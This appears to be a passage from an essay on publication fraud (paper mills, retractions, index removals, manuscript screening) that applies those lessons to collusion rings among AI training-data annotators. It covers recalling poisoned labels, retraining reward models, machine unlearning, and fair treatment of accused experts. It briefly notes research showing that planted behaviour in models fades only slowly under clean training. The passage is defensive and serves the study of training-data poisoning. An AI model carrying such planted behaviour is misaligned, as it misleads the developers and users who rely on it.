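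A publisher that never re-examines its old papers will have a shorter median delay than one that does, so a short delay isn't necessarily a sign of diligence. IEEE gave little or no explanation for 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions, so outsiders can't tell what it found.

A clean-up can be slow even when the publisher notices the problem early, as happened at *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal. Its editors began investigating in 2021, when submissions jumped and several authors asked to change who was listed on their papers. By spring 2025 the journal had retracted 86 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup*. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that René Aquarius, a biomedical scientist at Radboud University, examined about 900 of the journal's articles and found signs of duplicated or manipulated images in a quarter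 of them.

In July 2025 *Bioengineered* stopped taking submissions to concentrate on the investigation, and its publisher put a warning on more than 1,000 articles. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) covers the latest batch of retractions, from October 2026. Most of the articles under warning are still unresolved five years after the first suspicions.

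A vendor can probably learn the most from the warnings. It can keep a suspect's labels out of new training runs from the day a credible doubt arises, and restore them if the doubt proves unfounded. This is easier with training data than with published papers, because a developer can hold back a label without announcing anything about the person who wrote it.

### When an index removes a journal

Many universities give credit only for papers in journals covered by a major index, so removal from an index makes a journal much less attractive to authors. Elsevier's *Science of the Total Environment* published over 10,000 articles in 2024. Clarivate removed it from Web of Science in November 2025, and it had published fewer than 1,000 articles in 2026 by the time Retraction Watch reported on it. It had also retracted 165 papers by then, at least 50 of them handled by editors who had collaborated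 with the authors. Removal seems to put pressure on a publisher, but it also penalises honest authors who published in the journal.

It puts much less pressure on the businesses that sell publication. Richardson and colleagues tracked one of them, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), through archived copies of its website. ARDA lists journals in which it guarantees customers publication. The list had 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024, and 188 different journals appeared on it over the whole period.

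Scopus, Elsevier's index, later dropped 13 of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA listed in 2020. It dropped a third of ARDA's list compared with 0.5 percent of all its journals, so it was dropping the right ones. But in May 2021 ARDA took a group of dropped journals off its website and then listed new ones. Its customers needed an indexed journal and hardly cared which one. For example, a journal on its list about the care of people with HIV published an article on roasting hazelnuts.

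An account dealer like "Mugo" can replace banned annotation accounts in the same way. Members of a ring of genuine chemists can't easily acquire new doctorates and new names, so exclusion should work better against them than against a dealer, at least until they apply to another vendor.

### Is fraud growing faster than the response?

Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of papers that experts suspect came from paper mills. The number of these papers doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and all scientific papers every 15. At those rates, suspected paper mill output grows sixteenfold in six years, while retractions grow three-and-a-half-fold. Luís Amaral, one of the researchers, compared fighting this fraud to "emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon" in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’*.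 Web of Science and Scopus each drop around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish suspected paper mill work.

Publishers reply that retractions are rising because people have finally started looking for problems. MDPI's *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* sorts the industry's 2025 retractions by their most serious cause. Compromised review and paper mills account for 43 percent, citation problems for 23 percent, and manipulated images or data for 15 percent. Citation cartels make up 13 percent of the citation cases, or about 3 percent of all retractions. MDPI attributes the increase in paper mill retractions to a joint effort to find the culprits, and warns that one large batch can distort a year's figures.

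This view is convenient for a publisher, but good evidence supports it. Hindawi has retracted 320 of every 10,000 papers and Elsevier about four, according to Oppenlaender. Much of Hindawi's total came after Wiley bought the company and investigated it. Richardson and colleagues accept that changes in detection may have distorted their trends, and that large-scale fraud may have gone unnoticed for a long time.

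Many suspected papers remain unretracted even after someone has identified them. Of 29,956 papers on the list, publishers had retracted 8,589, or 28.7 percent, leaving 21,367. Some of those may be genuine and some were probably awaiting a decision, but Richardson and colleagues expect that publishers will eventually retract only about a quarter of suspected paper mill output.

### Stopping papers before publication

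*The Research Integrity Hub* (van Rossum, 2024) describes how the STM Integrity Hub, run by the publishers' association STM, screens manuscripts while journals are still considering them. Journals' submission systems automatically send manuscripts to the Hub, which runs them through several screening tools. One checks whether another journal is considering the same paper. Such duplicate submissions often indicate a paper mill, and a publisher can't see them from its own records. Other tools look for references to retracted work or for text typical of paper mills. Integrity staff also maintain a shared list of fake domains and email addresses. Each publisher decides what to do about a warning.

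Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature and has chaired the Hub's governing board, called the collaboration "quite remarkable" in Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit*. In spring 2024 the Hub screened about 20,000 manuscripts a month. According to STM (2026), it now screens 200,000 a month from more than 50 publishers, using 20 tools, and intercepts about 1,000 of them on suspicion of paper mill activity.

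The effect on fraud is harder to judge. In late 2025 STM also reported about 1,000 interceptions a month, but from 125,000 manuscripts, so the rate has since fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 percent. These figures are publishers' rounded estimates, and the publishers that joined later may attract less fraud. Some publishers believe that up to one in seven of their submissions come from paper mills, so either their own checks catch most of these or the Hub misses them. An author can also take an intercepted paper to a journal outside the Hub, so we can't tell from the number of interceptions how many papers are never published.

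### Recalling labels

Withdrawing a discredited annotator's labels requires the vendor's records of who did the work and the developer's records of where the labels were used.

| Record | Who holds it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote, checked and reassigned each item | Vendor | Finding everything a ring member touched |
| Each version of the label, including rejected ones | Vendor | Restoring good work that the ring blocked |
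| Which dataset versions include the item | Developer | Finding the affected training files |
| Which training runs, automatic judges and benchmarks used them | Developer | Finding the affected models and scores |

Every item therefore needs a permanent code that both companies keep. If a developer merges several vendors' data and drops the codes, it may know that a ring worked on its chemistry data but not which labels to remove.

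A recall can cover a large share of the tasks in a small field. Suppose six chemists write 16 tasks each, a randomly chosen colleague checks each task, and the vendor then discovers that two of the six colluded. On average, one colluder will have written and the other checked about six of the 96 tasks. An honest colleague will have checked a colluder's work in about 26 more, and the roles will be reversed in another 26. A recall of everything the two wrote or checked would therefore cover about 58 tasks, or 60 percent of the total.

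Withdrawing all 58 tasks would leave very little chemistry data and discard a lot of good work. It makes more sense to have an outside specialist redo the six that no honest person has judged, then check a sample of the rest, starting with subjects where the ring had something to gain. This resembles COPE's offer of a fresh review. The vendor should also look at work by honest chemists that the colluders rejected.

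The contract has to specify who pays for a recall. If the vendor bears the whole cost, it has a strong reason not to look for collusion rings. A developer could agree to share the cost if the vendor reports the collusion promptly, and leave the vendor to pay all of it if somebody else discovers the collusion.

### Repairing a trained model

Deleting a label from a dataset keeps it out of future training, but doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model in many small steps, each of which depends on the ones before, so no single part of the finished model contains the label. Retracting a paper has a similar limit. Studies that Oppenlaender reviews have found that researchers go on citing retracted papers, and that some retracted findings have reached government policy documents.

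The reliable fix is to retrain without the bad labels. For a reward model, this takes fairly little compute. In the earlier example of two colluders among six chemists, the reward model fitted to all the labels put answer B ahead by 0.13. Refitting it without the colluders' labels puts answer A ahead by 0.85.

Adding good labels is a poor substitute for removing bad ones. If each of the six annotators supplied 16 labels, 47 percent of the 96 favour A. Removing the colluders' 32 labels raises that share to 70 percent. Without removing them, it would take another 128 honest labels, 70 percent of them for A, to raise the share to 60 percent.

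The main model takes more work to repair, because the developer has already used the faulty reward model's scores to train it. The developer has to go back to a copy of the main model saved before that stage, then repeat that stage and every later one. The developer may also have used the main model's answers to train other models, which would then need repair too. Saving a copy before each new batch of expert data takes storage space, but it can spare the developer from starting over.

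Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data without repeating all the training. One approach is to divide the data into parts before training, train a separate model on each part and combine their outputs. If ten reward models each learn from different annotators, two colluders can affect at most two models, and the developer has to retrain only those two to get the same result as if the colluders had never taken part. But with six chemists, at least four of the ten models would learn no chemistry, and the main model would still need retraining if it had learned from the combined scores.

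The alternative is to adjust the finished model, for example by training it to move away from the ring's choices. This takes much less compute, but it doesn't ensure that the result matches a model trained without the ring's labels. Colluders also answer many questions honestly, so training the model to reject everything they wrote would introduce some new mistakes. Continuing to train on clean data isn't reliable either, since it weakened planted behaviour only slowly in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

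In 2026, a developer that needs to be sure about a large model therefore still has to retrain it from a clean copy. Adjustments that take less compute are reasonable when the ring's aim was narrow and outside experts can test for it afterwards, but they are a bad choice when nobody knows the aim, because then nobody knows what to test.

### Sharing warnings between competitors

Oppenlaender counted 5,661 authors with retractions at two or more publishers, 855 of whom had at least five. An earlier warning to other publishers might have stopped some of them. COPE runs a confidential forum where its publisher members can warn one another, and Frontiers has offered to share its evidence about the network it found.

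Vendors have stronger reasons to keep quiet about a collusion ring. Their contracts may forbid them to reveal whose project the ring worked on, and admitting to it could send customers to a rival. A vendor that recruits specialists by name also won't want to tell competitors who those specialists are. Competing companies that agree not to hire someone may have to justify the agreement to competition authorities, and in Europe data protection law limits what they can share about that person.

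Vendors could most safely share information about fraud methods, such as forged document templates, leaked test answers and the addresses of sites that trade accounts, much as the Hub's members share fake domains. This information wouldn't identify honest experts or customers' projects, and it would help most against account dealers.

It would do little against a few real chemists who move from vendor to vendor, so keeping a list of their names is tempting. Publishers discussed such lists at a forum that COPE summarised in *Ethical considerations of using and maintaining watchlists* (2024). Participants suggested that people should be told they are on a list and be able to appeal, that only integrity staff should see it, and that an entry should prompt closer scrutiny rather than a penalty. COPE itself does not recommend lists that stop anyone from publishing.

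These limits matter even more in annotation, where a list could cut someone off from a whole line of work. In the earlier example, about ten of the 19 experts the test flagged were honest. If vendors shared the results of such tests, those ten could lose work everywhere because of one company's false alarm. A vendor should share a name only after a full investigation, and the entry should expire after a few years. A neutral body could also hold the entries and tell other vendors only that a finding exists and whom to ask about it, so that they would have to look at the evidence themselves.

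### What an accused expert needs

Publishers have not settled how to treat accused people fairly when there are hundreds of cases at once. *How to Address Paper Mills*, from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), lists timely due process among the open questions. Oppenlaender's data include 98 reinstated papers, about one for every 470 retractions, and Elsevier reinstated 86 of them. Reinstatements may be rare because publishers seldom make mistakes, or because few authors get a serious chance to challenge one.

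COPE advises journals not to reveal the signs that gave a paper mill away, since the mill would learn to avoid them. This is sensible, but accused experts need to know the accusation to answer it. A vendor could show the expert the disputed tasks and name the alleged connection to another annotator while keeping its detection thresholds secret. An honest spectroscopist, for example, could then explain that both annotators had followed an old version of the guidelines or had trained in the same laboratory.

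Someone other than the accuser should decide the case. Richardson and colleagues want science to separate detection, investigation and punishment, and to remove people with a conflict of interest from each. A vendor could let its data team flag a pair of annotators, have an outside specialist judge the pair's work without knowing whose it is, and have a manager from another project decide. The vendor could afford this because few cases should get that far.

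The vendor also needs to pay the expert during the inquiry. Setting labels aside costs the expert nothing if the vendor still pays for finished work, but a suspension without pay punishes the expert before anyone has reached a decision. An inquiry that lasts months could do as much harm as a ban, so the vendor should set a deadline and lift the suspension if the inquiry isn't finished by then. The vendor can keep the labels out of training for longer if doubts remain.

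An author can challenge a retraction in court. Retraction Watch describes one who sued to block the retraction of a paper on COVID-19 vaccines, and lost. Few annotators could afford to sue over a short contract, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from asking colleagues to support their account. The agreement should let them show the evidence to a lawyer and to one independent expert. If the vendor was wrong, it should restore the annotator's rating and labels and send a correction to everyone it warned.
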